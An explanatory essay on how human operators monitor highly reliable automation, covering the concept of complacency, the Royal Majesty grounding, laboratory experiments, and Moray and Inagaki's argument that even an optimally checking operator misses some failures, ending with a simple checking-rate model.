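# Eutactic monitoring: why an operator who checks automation at the optimal rate can still miss rare failures

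## How people watch automated systems, and what complacency was taken to mean

Pilots with an autopilot engaged, ships' officers with satellite navigation and operators in chemical plant control rooms all supervise machines that almost never fail. When one does fail, the person in charge sometimes notices too late or not at all. Accident investigators and psychologists have often blamed this on a kind of carelessness commonly called complacency. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, two researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), objected that a missed failure alone cannot show complacency. Even an operator who checks a highly reliable machine exactly as often as is rational, whom Moray called "eutactic", will miss some of its failures.

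### Watching one machine among other duties

Automation rarely removes the operator. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. This usually includes monitoring the automatic system, and taking over or calling someone more experienced when it goes wrong. She found it strange that a company would install a control system because it does the work better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure it is working properly.

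Human-factors researchers call this job supervisory monitoring, and it is seldom the operator's only job. A pilot in cruise also talks to air traffic control, calculates fuel and watches the weather. The pilot can look in only one place at a time, so every glance at the autopilot's display takes time from something else. Checking the automation can cancel the benefit of having it. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

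Operators cannot look at everything all the time, so they sample. When an airliner's autopilot is holding altitude, for example, each look the pilot takes at the altimeter to see whether the autopilot is working properly is a *check*, and the number of checks per minute or per hour is the *checking rate*. Suppose the pilot checks every 60 seconds, and the aircraft drifts slowly enough that the error is visible and correctable for 40 seconds after the autopilot fails. Those 40 seconds are the *detection window*. If the autopilot fails 30 seconds after a check, the next check falls inside the window and the pilot catches the error. If it fails 10 seconds after a check, the window closes before the next check. The result is a *missed failure*, one that the operator does not notice in time to act on it. This pilot never skips a check, yet misses every failure that begins in the first 20 seconds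 after one, which is a third of all failures if they are equally likely at any moment.

*Reliability* is the share of occasions on which the automation does its job correctly, while a *failure rate* is the number of failures per unit of time. If an autopilot fails once in 10,000 flying hours, a pilot who checks it every minute will check it about 600,000 times per failure and find nothing wrong almost every time.

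An alarm can do much of the monitoring. Bainbridge thought alarms were necessary for unlikely faults, because people cannot keep watching for something that rarely happens. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself is not working, and she doubted that operators would once the automation had run acceptably for a long time.

### Complacency as a category

In April 1976 NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a confidential service for pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else in aviation to report hazards they had met. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months. In *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) listed growing automation among the problems they meant to study. In one of their examples, radar data processing failed for five minutes at the Miami air traffic control centre.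 The indicator that should have warned controllers of a frozen display also failed, so their screens went on showing an apparently normal picture.

Complacency became one of the categories ASRS analysts used to code such reports. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, quotes the definition as "self-satisfaction" that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of ...". Later writers usually date this definition to 1976 and cite the first quarterly report for it, but the wording does not appear there.

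This definition depends mainly on the word "unjustified". A pilot who has watched an autopilot hold its altitude for ten years has excellent grounds for assuming that it is holding it now. If one day it isn't, the assumption is false but can still be reasonable. The definition gives no way to tell a false assumption from an unjustified one, and an analyst reading an incident report already knows that the assumption was false.

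Human-factors researcher Earl Wiener raised early doubts about the word in his 1981 paper "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" Innes-Jones, in *Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents* (2012), quotes a passage from it that attributes complacency to "the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience, training and knowledge. In the same passage, the effects of complacency include crews hurrying through checklists and failing to monitor their instruments closely. Innes-Jones observes that this describes the causes and symptoms of complacency without defining it. If experience is a cause, complacency is also hard to prevent, because few airlines would want less experienced crews.

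Definitions multiplied after that. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, lists some that only replace the word with another label, such as overconfidence, a low index of suspicion or loss of situation awareness. Everyday use is broader still. In one case from the NASA ASRS newsletter, a small Cessna lost engine power 1,500 feet above the ground and came down short of the airfield. The pilot blamed complacency, meaning that they had overlooked part of a checklist. The incident involved no failure of automation and no lapse in monitoring it.

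### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose within an hour of departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known point, heading and speed without fully correcting for wind and current. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and from then on displayed SOL and DR in small letters to show that it had no satellite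 position and was dead reckoning. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read the marker that flagged the data as invalid, so it kept steering by the receiver's estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship west of its track.

The ship had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from a position the autopilot calculated by its own dead reckoning. But the GPS receiver was now dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed readings, so the two positions agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound. The officers had come to depend on that alarm, and probably did not know it could fail in this way.

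The error went undetected for more than 34 hours by the NTSB's count, which gave the crew plenty of time to find it by other means. Toward the end, the evidence mounted. The chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes without confirming it by eye. On the following watch, lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and the second officer did nothing. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had. When a lookout later reported blue and white water dead ahead, he again did nothing.

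The NTSB's statement of probable cause listed the watch officers' "overreliance" on the automation first, followed by the company's failure to train them, faults in the design of the equipment and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. The word complacency does not appear in the statement, but the explanation resembles the ASRS definition, and the NTSB's analysis cites a 1993 laboratory paper on "automation-induced complacency" as evidence that people monitor automation poorly. The NTSB suggested that because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, the officers may have concluded that they no longer needed a second source of position. As a result, they did not compare sources and so missed the failure.

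Calling the cause "overreliance" also faults the officers, since the word means relying on something more than one should. That judgment does not rest on hindsight alone, because traditional seamanship calls for at least two independent sources of position, and the officers fell short of that standard. However, the standard does not specify how often to compare the two sources.

The NTSB also judged that the ship probably would not have grounded if its automation had been properly designed and integrated. *On Your Watch*, a paper on bridge automation, re-examines the same events and looks for the remedy in machines that work better with their crews. People can easily overlook the automation's design once someone has said "complacency". Innes-Jones warns that the word inclines investigators to blame an individual and to focus on the last thing that went wrong.

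### Three ways to miss a failure

An operator can miss a failure by looking too rarely, by looking without noticing it, or by losing attention during a long watch. Discussions of complacency tend to treat these as the same problem, although we can distinguish them in the Royal Majesty's voyage.

If an operator checks too seldom, no check falls inside the detection window. Besides GPS, the ship had a receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system based on radio stations on land. The receiver showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, so one careful comparison late in the voyage should have revealed the GPS error. The second officer testified that he did not use Loran-C to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at five and at six in the afternoon and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the ship being many miles off its track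 by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

The officers did check the GPS receiver itself. The master wanted a position on the chart every hour, so the officer on watch read the latitude and longitude off the receiver and plotted them. They took about thirty readings over the voyage, with SOL and DR on the same small display. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant, and all of them testified that they had not seen them. Bainbridge had described the problem twelve years earlier. Requiring a written log is a classic way to keep an operator's attention on a steady process, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The NTSB suggested that the officers may also have learned to ignore the letters, which had appeared many times before during brief losses of signal. Reading the coordinates twice as often would probably not have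 helped the officers notice them.

Declining attention has the longest laboratory history of any explanation, but it explains little about the Royal Majesty. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies for the finding that when very little happens at a source, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on it for more than about half an hour. Watches on the Royal Majesty lasted four hours, long enough for attention to fade. But the letters were already showing when officers came on duty for eight successive watches, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue.

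Analysts of incident reports also find that pilots fail to monitor for different reasons. Gawron reports an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 ASRS incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the leading problem. The most common reason for it was distraction by another task, while lapses of vigilance and over-reliance on automation were separate, less common categories. People choose what they report to ASRS, so the proportions may not hold for aviation as a whole.

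The remedies also differ. Larger letters or a louder alarm would help an officer who looks without noticing, and shorter watches would help one whose attention fades. More frequent checks would help only an officer who looks too rarely, who is also the one most fairly called complacent.

But "too seldom" implies that some rate would have been often enough, and none of the definitions includes one. The ASRS category uses the term "non-vigilance", and the passage from Wiener's paper describes crews who do not monitor "closely", but neither defines how much vigilance is enough or how close the monitoring should be. The Royal Majesty's officers did have required intervals. Majesty Cruise Line required them to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, without specifying how, and the master required a plotted position every hour. The NTSB records no reason for either interval.

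## Experiments that equated missed failures with complacency, 1989–1999

Accident reports are a poor guide to how closely people watch automation, because they omit the thousands of hours in which an operator checked a machine and found it working. In the late 1980s psychologists began studying this in the laboratory, where they could make automation fail on schedule and count how many failures people caught.

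### Watching a radar screen

The US Federal Aviation Administration was then planning software to warn air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The planners accepted that the software would miss some conflicts, which controllers would have to catch. Researchers at the agency's medical institute in Oklahoma City suspected that controllers would come to depend on the warnings and search less for conflicts themselves. Two of them, Thackray and Touchstone, tested this idea on forty university students in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989).

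Each student watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a small block of text beside it showing its altitude and speed. From time to time three Xs replaced an altitude, which was easy to spot. At other times two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, and a student could find them only by comparing altitudes across the screen. Both kinds of event lasted 90 seconds, which was the detection window. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced pairs of aircraft at the same altitude. It announced 22 of the 24 pairs in a session, missing one in the first half hour and another near the end.

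Students with the aid took 28.2 seconds on average to find the first conflict it missed, while students who had worked without an aid took 14.1 seconds. On the second failure the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students slowed down. Over both failures, the aided students caught 35 of 40 conflicts and the unaided students 36 of 40.

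Thackray and Touchstone expected the aid to do the most harm late in the session, but they found no such effect. They suggested motivation was the reason. They had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, and in their experience students took these simulations seriously.

The experiment's design may also have contributed to the near-equal scores. Students had 90 seconds to find each conflict, so one could take twice as long as another and still have half a minute to spare. The scores were therefore a poor measure of how closely each group was watching. Students with the aid also had a reason to keep scanning, because it did not report the Xs, which appeared in the same blocks of text as the altitudes. Both groups found the Xs equally fast throughout the two hours, and the researchers took this as a sign that scanning had stayed steady. They warned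 against applying the result to real controllers, whose aids would fail far less often.

### Three tasks at once

The students in Oklahoma City had no other task to do. Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at the Catholic University of America in Washington, worked with several colleagues on a simulation that added two other tasks. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a short report for the US Navy, described the method. The best-known result appeared a year later in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the laboratory paper that the NTSB later cited in its report on the Royal Majesty.

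Twenty-four adults sat at a computer that simulated three parts of a pilot's work in separate windows. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two tanks at a set level. The third window showed four temperature and pressure gauges, which software monitored. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted from its normal position. If the software caught the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected the gauge within four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the gauge went back to normal by itself.

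For half of the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that constant reliability would make people complacent. They based this on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people who keep meeting a device in the same way form an opinion of it early and then stop questioning it.

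The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In all eleven later blocks, the people whose automation varied in reliability caught more of its failures. They caught 82% on average, compared with 33% for the people whose automation had constant reliability. In another experiment in the 1993 paper, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether reliability was constant or variable.

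The participants had also caught most faults during practice, when they did all three tasks by hand, so load alone cannot explain the 33%. But the instructions changed when the software took over the gauges, and some of the decline may have come from participants following them. During practice, the experimenters asked for equal attention to all three tasks. Once the software was running, they told participants to focus on tracking and fuel while still supervising the automation and responding to anything it missed.

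Instructions cannot explain the difference between constant and variable automation, because everyone received the same ones. The absolute level of reliability cannot explain it either. People whose software missed seven faults in every block did no better than people whose software missed two, which surprised the researchers. For the last twenty minutes, the researchers switched the software off without warning to simulate a complete breakdown. The people used to constant automation improved, but they still caught fewer faults than the people used to variable automation.

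### From a state of mind to a score

The Navy report called complacency "poorly defined" and quoted the ASRS definition, which refers to "self-satisfaction" and "unjustified assumption". Both are states of mind, but the experiment measured key presses and reaction times, so it treated complacency as missing the automation's failures or detecting them slowly. The researchers did not record where participants looked or measure how much they trusted the software. They claimed that their results were the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

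Defining complacency by missed failures requires a standard for how many misses are too many, since almost everybody misses some. The researchers applied such a standard loosely in a second experiment in the Navy report, in which eighteen people supervised software that had taken over one of their three tasks and occasionally drifted or reacted late. Afterwards they listed the lapses they had noticed, reporting 50% of those in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Parasuraman and colleagues judged the supervision of tracking and gauges "adequate". These figures are not directly comparable with the 33%, because remembering lapses is different from correcting faults within ten seconds, but neither experiment established the percentage at which adequate supervision becomes complacency.

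The gap between the two groups could come from looking at the gauges twice a minute instead of five times a minute. With a ten-second window, a participant who looked at perfectly regular intervals and recognised every fault that was showing would catch a third of the failures by looking every 30 seconds and about 83% by looking every 12 seconds. Real people are less regular and less accurate than this.

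Whether checking twice a minute is too seldom depends on what else the participant could do with the time and on the consequences of missing a fault. In this simulation, a missed fault affected only the score, since the gauge soon corrected itself, and the instructions put the other two tasks first. Moray and Inagaki later complained mainly that no best rate had been calculated, and *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* eventually provided one for a simulation of this type.

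### Automation that fails once

Software that misses at least two faults every ten minutes is very different from an autopilot. Its supervisor faces at least a dozen failures an hour, so the next one can't be very surprising. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could also limit performance at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but they had not tested automation that reliable.

In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to realistic conditions by having the automation fail only once in a session. When participants also had to do the other tasks, only about half of them caught the failure.

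This result is more worrying than the 33%, because the failures pilots face are single and unexpected. It also reveals less about each participant, because one failure gives only one outcome, caught or missed. If everyone in the group had checked the gauges at the same rate, and that rate gave each person an even chance of catching the fault, about half would have missed it. The score would have been the same if half the group had watched attentively and the other half had ignored the gauges.

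In 1999, De Waard and colleagues published an experiment on a single failure in automated driving. Dick de Waard and Karel Brookhuis also describe it in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's conference volume, *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). Twenty people rode in a simulated car that steered itself and controlled its own speed on an automated highway. They could take over only by pressing the brake. In the last scenario, another car suddenly merged extremely close in front. The sensor failed to detect it, and the automation did nothing. No alarm sounded, though a light on the dashboard went out. Half of the drivers did not respond, and another 14% responded very late.

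De Waard and Brookhuis treat this as evidence of complacency, by which they mean relying too much on a system. But the drivers do not seem to have been looking away. When the emergency began, their heart rates changed in the pattern typical of someone whose attention has been caught. Many said afterwards that they were surprised the system had not reacted. At least some of them seem to have seen the other car and waited for the automation to brake. These drivers needed to doubt the automation sooner, and looking at the road more often would not have helped. They had little reason to doubt it, since it had been driving for them until then.

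These drivers did poorly on the automated highway even though they had almost nothing else to do, whereas people monitoring the gauges caught nearly everything once their other tasks were removed. Drivers may do better when they keep part of the job. De Waard and Brookhuis cite a simulator study by Stanton and colleagues in which eight of twelve drivers steered or braked effectively when adaptive cruise control failed. This system controls the car's speed but leaves the steering to the driver. The comparison is only suggestive because the groups were small and the kinds of failure differed.

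An experiment by Desmond and colleagues, described in the same chapter, is better evidence that automation itself makes a difference, because it included a manual condition. Drivers completed one automated and one manual ride of 40 minutes each. On the automated ride, the system failed and let the car drift toward the edge of the road. On the manual ride, gusts of wind pushed it the same way. Drivers recovered less well from the automation failures, even though the experimenters had warned them that this could happen.

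### Gauges in the line of sight

In Parasuraman's simulation, the gauges were in a separate window from the tracking task. A participant watching the tracking target could easily miss a moving pointer, and the simplest explanation of the misses is that people were looking somewhere else.

Duley and colleagues tested this explanation in 1997 by laying the automated gauges over the tracking display, so that anyone following the target had the pointers directly in view. If people missed failures only because they were looking elsewhere, this should have removed most of the problem, but participants were still poor at detecting the automation's failures.

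Operators can miss a failure while looking straight at the display, as the Royal Majesty's officers did with the letters on their GPS receiver. Looking elsewhere doesn't explain these misses, so the number of times an operator checked the display is not evidence for or against complacency in such cases.

The idea of a checking rate could still hold if a check is a brief shift of attention rather than an eye movement. A participant might follow the target for half a minute, attend to the gauges for a moment and return to the target, all without looking away. This is plausible, and it would make the overlaid display much like the separate ones. But eye-movement records would not capture such checks, so it would be very hard to show that somebody had made too few.

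### Could the participants have watched more closely?

These experiments leave little doubt that people miss more failures when software takes over a task and other work competes for their attention. Whether any participants looked too seldom is a separate question. The best evidence that some did is the contrast between constant and variable automation. Each group as a whole met an average of four and a half failures per block, with the same screens and instructions. Yet the people with variable automation caught more than twice as many failures, and their tracking and fuel management were not measurably worse. If monitoring more closely really did not harm the other tasks, the people with constant automation had no good reason to monitor less closely.

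Parasuraman and colleagues relied on this finding to argue that the better group had not simply taken effort away from its other tasks. But with only twelve people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small decline in performance on those tasks. In the other experiment in the same report, fuel scores varied so much between people that an apparent benefit of automation failed to reach significance. There is also reason to expect some decline. In the 1993 paper, removing tracking and fuel management raised detection to nearly 100%, which suggests that those tasks had been drawing attention away from the gauges.

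The extra vigilance of the people with variable automation may therefore have hurt their performance in ways the scores did not measure. They may even have watched the gauges more than was worthwhile, since the experimenters had asked them to concentrate on something else. A score of 33% could come from someone who neglected the gauges or from someone who divided their time sensibly, and we can't tell which without knowing how much a missed fault matters and how much each look takes away from other work.

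## Moray and Inagaki's objection, 2000–2003

Moray and Inagaki did experiments on trust before they turned to complacency. A publication list from Inagaki's laboratory at the University of Tsukuba, *自動化システムに対する信頼と過信* ("Trust and overtrust in automated systems"), includes joint papers from 1997 onward on how people trust machines. The list also includes "Attention and complacency", dated 2001 there but 2000 by most writers, and a 2001 conference paper, "A mathematical model for dynamic allocation of visual attention". Moray returned to the subject alone in 2003 with "Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour".

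Moray and Inagaki objected that the reasoning was circular, because researchers had inferred complacency from missed failures and then used complacency to explain the misses. To avoid this, researchers have to observe how the operator monitors, whether or not the operator catches the failure, and compare that with how the operator ought to monitor.

### The argument step by step

Reconstructed as a list of premises, the argument runs as follows:

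1. An operator's attention is limited, so looking at one source of information means not looking at others.
2. A rational operator therefore checks each source in proportion to how often it needs checking.
3. Highly reliable automation rarely needs checking.
4. So a rational operator who supervises reliable automation is usually looking at something else.
5. Some failures will begin, and become irreversible, while the operator is looking at something else. The rational operator will miss those.
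6. A negligent operator also misses failures. A missed failure therefore does not separate the rational operator from the negligent one.

The first premise was old and fairly secure. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) started from it in their NASA report, *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, but left open whether anyone could attend to two sources in the same place at once. Duley and colleagues put two sources in the same place when they laid gauges over the tracking display.

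In the second premise, "needs checking" could mean that a display changes quickly or that missing a change would be serious. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) traces an old disagreement on this point. Paul Fitts and colleagues had recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and concluded that pilots look most often at the most important instruments. Moray later suggested that those instruments might simply have had the fastest-moving pointers. Fitts had not recorded how the pointers moved, so his data could not be used to test which explanation was right. For reliable automation, the two meanings imply very different rates of checking, since an autopilot's altitude reading barely moves for hours and yet an unnoticed failure could kill everyone on board.

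The step from the fourth premise to the fifth also requires the detection window to be shorter than some of the gaps between checks. A pilot who checks every 60 seconds misses some failures if the window is 40 seconds, but none if it is two minutes. The argument therefore does little to excuse the officers of the Royal Majesty, since it would be hard to defend any standard that let them go more than 34 hours without comparing their GPS with another source of position.

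The fifth premise also assumes that failures come without warning. Moray knew of evidence that they often do not. In a 2004 conference keynote, published in Vincenzi's *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (2004), he described studies by Iosif, who spent nearly 700 hours observing skilled operators in Romania, mainly in power stations and refineries. These operators understood their plants well enough to anticipate trouble, and they tended to be looking in the right place even when a rare disturbance occurred. Such operators will miss fewer failures than their checking rate alone would suggest. The argument therefore applies best to failures that nobody can anticipate, such as a cable working loose behind a panel.

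### Complacent, eutactic and sceptical

Moray replaced the single accusation of complacency with three categories. An operator who checks less often than the optimal rate is *complacent*, one who checks at that rate is *eutactic* (from the Greek for "well ordered"), and one who checks more often is *sceptical*. If the optimal rate for an autopilot were one check a minute, a pilot who checked every three minutes would be complacent and one who checked every 20 seconds would be sceptical.

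A sceptical pilot, who checks the automation more often than the optimal rate, loses time that would be better spent on the radio, the fuel and the weather. People in safety work tend to overlook this because they treat more vigilance as always better.

These terms describe an operator's behaviour regardless of the outcome. A complacent pilot may retire without ever meeting a failure, while a sceptical one may still miss a failure that is visible for only five seconds. The scale also leaves out self-satisfaction, the state of mind that the ASRS definition put first. An anxious, overworked operator who knows that the automation needs more attention than it is getting is complacent in Moray's sense, although hardly anyone would call that person self-satisfied.

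A railway incident shows how easily people judge behaviour by its outcome. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation consultancy, recounts a near miss near Doncaster in May 2015, when a track team walked back from a work site after lunch without first having trains stopped. The team agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part. They had made the same walk earlier, also with trains running, and nothing had happened. If the second walk was complacent then so was the first, but only the second produced an investigation. (The team was not supervising automation, so "complacent" here has its everyday meaning.)

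The scores from the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues do not show where its participants fall on this scale. The group with constant automation may have been complacent and the group with variable automation eutactic. It is also possible that the constant-automation group was eutactic and the variable-automation group sceptical, or that both groups were on the same side of the optimum.

### Blaming the operator

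Moray and Inagaki also objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals, when the failure "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted by Aerossurance).

If an operator already checks at the best rate and still misses an unacceptable number of failures, telling the operator to be more careful can only make things worse, because extra checks take attention that is worth more on other tasks. Reducing the misses requires changing the system, for example by making failures take longer to do damage, fitting a better alarm, or taking away some of the operator's other work.

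Design can also be at fault when the operator does check too seldom. Operators judge how much checking a machine needs from what they know about it, and their employers and the machine's makers control much of that knowledge. An operator who has been told that an alarm covers every kind of failure has good reason to check less often. If the alarm misses some kinds, the operator will be complacent on Moray's scale through no fault of their own. His definition therefore separates whether someone checked too rarely from whether they deserve blame for it, while the everyday word "complacent" implies both.

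None of this clears operators in general. Some people do neglect machines that they know to need watching.

### The sampling theorem as a standard

A scale with an optimum in the middle is of no use until someone says where the optimum is. Moray proposed to take it from the sampling theorem, a result from communications engineering associated with Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon. Any fluctuating signal can be treated as a sum of smooth waves of different frequencies. If none of these has a frequency above W cycles per second (hertz, or Hz), the signal is *band-limited* and W is its *bandwidth*. The theorem states that regular samples taken more than 2W times a second determine such a signal completely, including its values between the samples. With samples T seconds apart, where T is less than 1/(2W), the signal at any time t is

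x(t) = Σ x(nT) · sin(π(t − nT)/T) / (π(t − nT)/T),

where the sum runs over every whole number n. Each sample contributes a ripple centred on the moment of the sample, and the ripples add up to the original curve. On this standard, an operator should look at a gauge about twice in the time its fastest component takes to complete one cycle.

The psychologist John Senders had tested whether people look as often as the theorem requires, in a 1964 paper described by Eisma and colleagues. Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The pointers moved randomly, with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz, so the theorem gave rates from one look every six seconds at the slowest dial to about 1.3 looks a second at the fastest. A camera filmed the students' eyes. The number of looks per second rose almost in a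 straight line with bandwidth (correlation 0.98). The best-fitting line was 0.05 + 2.44W, where W is the bandwidth in Hz, so the students looked a little more often than the theorem required.

Senders's later experiments did not reproduce this impressive fit. Five high school students, each with at least ten hours of training, watched six dials. The best-fitting line across four such experiments was 0.18 + 0.61W. The table compares this line with the theorem.

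| Bandwidth W (Hz) | Looks per second at the theorem's rate, 2W | Looks per second on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.47 |

By Moray's scale, these students were sceptical about the two slowest dials, eutactic about the third and complacent about the three fastest. But whether they count as complacent depends on what we assume a person can take in at a glance. If a person sees how fast the pointer is moving as well as where it is, a version of the theorem halves the required rate to W. By that standard, the students looked often enough at every dial, though their rate for the fastest was almost exactly the minimum.

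Eisma and colleagues point out that seeing the pointer's speed does not explain why six dials gave such a different line from four. Senders suspected that forgetting was the cause. The formula uses every past sample at full accuracy, but a person who looked at a slow dial 15 seconds ago may no longer remember where the pointer was. The extra looks at slow dials may therefore have been sensible for someone with an ordinary memory.

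People also do not look at regular intervals. Senders and colleagues had already proposed in 1966 that an observer decides when to look again partly from the last reading, returning sooner to a pointer that was near its limit. The equipment of the time could not record eye movements and pointers together. Eisma and colleagues later recorded both while 86 university students watched six dials. The overall looking rates closely resembled Senders's, and the chance that a student would look at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed. An operator who looks in this way may catch more than an operator who looks equally often but at regular intervals.

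### Why the theorem alone does not imply missed failures

There is a more basic difficulty with using the theorem in this argument. An operator who samples a band-limited signal fast enough, and who reads and remembers it perfectly, can reconstruct the whole curve. That includes every moment at which it crossed a limit. On this standard the eutactic operator misses nothing, which contradicts the fifth premise. (The reconstruction can come late, since the formula uses samples from after time t as well as before it. But this matters only when the detection window is short compared with the gap between looks.)

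The sampling theorem alone does not explain missed failures. One possible explanation is that a sudden failure is not band-limited. A pointer that jumps, or abruptly starts to drift, has components at arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite sampling rate guarantees full recovery of the signal. The bandwidth an operator learns from months of normal running also doesn't measure how often the machine breaks or how quickly things then go wrong.

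In an invented example, a temperature gauge's fastest normal swing lasts 1,000 seconds. Its bandwidth is 0.001 Hz, and the theorem's rate is about one look every 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. If a valve sticks, the operator has 60 seconds to notice and act. An operator who looks every 500 seconds will miss 88% of such failures. Looking every minute would catch them all, but would take more than eight times as many looks. Whether the extra looks are worthwhile depends on the operator's other tasks and on how much damage a stuck valve causes, and we can't work out either from the bandwidth.

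The difficulty is greatest for the automation that Moray and Inagaki had in mind. Crossman, who studied process-plant operators in the 1960s and 1970s, argued that what matters is the "effective bandwidth", the highest frequency at which random disturbances are large enough to push a reading outside its permitted range. An autopilot that holds its altitude almost perfectly has an effective bandwidth close to zero. Under a literal reading of the standard, the pilot should almost never check it, and a pilot who followed that rule would miss nearly every failure. The third premise is right that reliable automation needs few looks, but the number must also depend on how serious a failure would be.

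Competition from other tasks can also cause misses, even when every signal is band-limited. The four dials in Senders's first experiment had a combined bandwidth of 1.2 Hz and required 2.4 looks a second, which left about four tenths of a second for each look, including eye movement. The six dials had the same combined bandwidth, but by the fitted line the high school students managed only about 1.8 looks a second. An observer who can't reach the required rate has to neglect something. The theorem gives the rate each dial needs on its own, but not a way to choose among dials when the total rate is unattainable. Senders didn't have to make that choice because all his dials mattered equally.

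Moray saw most of these gaps. In his keynote in Vincenzi's volume, he wrote that a simple model like Senders's was inadequate and called for one that also accounted for permitted error, memory, the relations between instruments and the relative value of watching each one. He cited his own work with Inagaki as a recent attempt at a general model, and admitted that he had joined the rush to build new models without paying enough attention to the old ones. He was asking for a model that predicts what operators do rather than a standard for what they should do, but a standard must account for at least as much. Crossman and two colleagues had already concluded in 1974 that bandwidth gave only a minimum sampling rate, and that even a moderately accurate estimate required the cost of sampling and the growth of the operator's uncertainty between looks.

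Carbonell's 1966 model, one of the older ones, comes close to what the argument requires. It treats instruments as customers in a queue for the operator's attention. Looking at one instrument postpones the others, and the chance that a waiting instrument has gone out of bounds keeps growing. As Eisma and colleagues summarise it, the best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk, which combines that chance with how serious going out of bounds would be. A reliable machine can therefore wait a long time before its risk exceeds that of everything else, however serious its failure would be. An operator who follows the policy exactly will sometimes be looking at another instrument when the machine fails.

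## Why the best checking rate can still miss failures

A rational operator who divides attention among several instruments will sometimes be looking at the wrong one. To work out how often this leads to a missed failure, we have to assign a loss to each look and each miss. The simplest model that includes both losses has one operator and one machine. It only illustrates where the missed failures come from, and is not Moray and Inagaki's own model.

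### The assumptions

- Failures begin at random moments and without warning, at an average rate of λ per minute.
- Each failure has a detection window of w minutes. If the operator looks during that time, the failure does no harm.
- The operator checks at irregular moments, s times a minute on average, and every look at a failed machine reveals the failure.
- Each check costs c, mainly because it takes the operator away from other work. Each missed failure costs M, in the same units as c.

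Maintenance engineers call the detection window the "delay time". Jodejko-Pietruczuk and Werbińska-Wojciechowska (2014), in *Expected maintenance costs model for time-delayed technical systems in various reliability structures*, define it as the time from when someone could first notice a fault until its repair can wait no longer. In their model the delay varies from one fault to the next, whereas here it is always w. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, described inspection as a rate of checks per unit of time and looked for the rate that minimised the cost of checking plus the expected loss from undetected failures. We can find the best checking rate for a person watching a machine in the same way.

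### The chance of a miss

The operator misses a failure when no check falls inside its detection window. To find the chance of this, divide the window into a large number n of short slices. The operator makes sw checks per window on average, so the chance of a check in any one slice is about sw/n. The chance of no check in any of the n slices is (1 − sw/n)ⁿ, and as the slices get thinner this approaches

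chance of a miss = e^(−sw),

where e is about 2.718. An operator who averages one check per window misses 37% of failures, one who averages two misses 14%, and one who averages five misses 0.7%. Each extra check per window cuts the misses to 37% of what they were. The first few checks therefore do most of the good, and no checking rate, however high, brings the chance of a miss to zero. (Perfectly regular checks could, but people don't look that regularly.)

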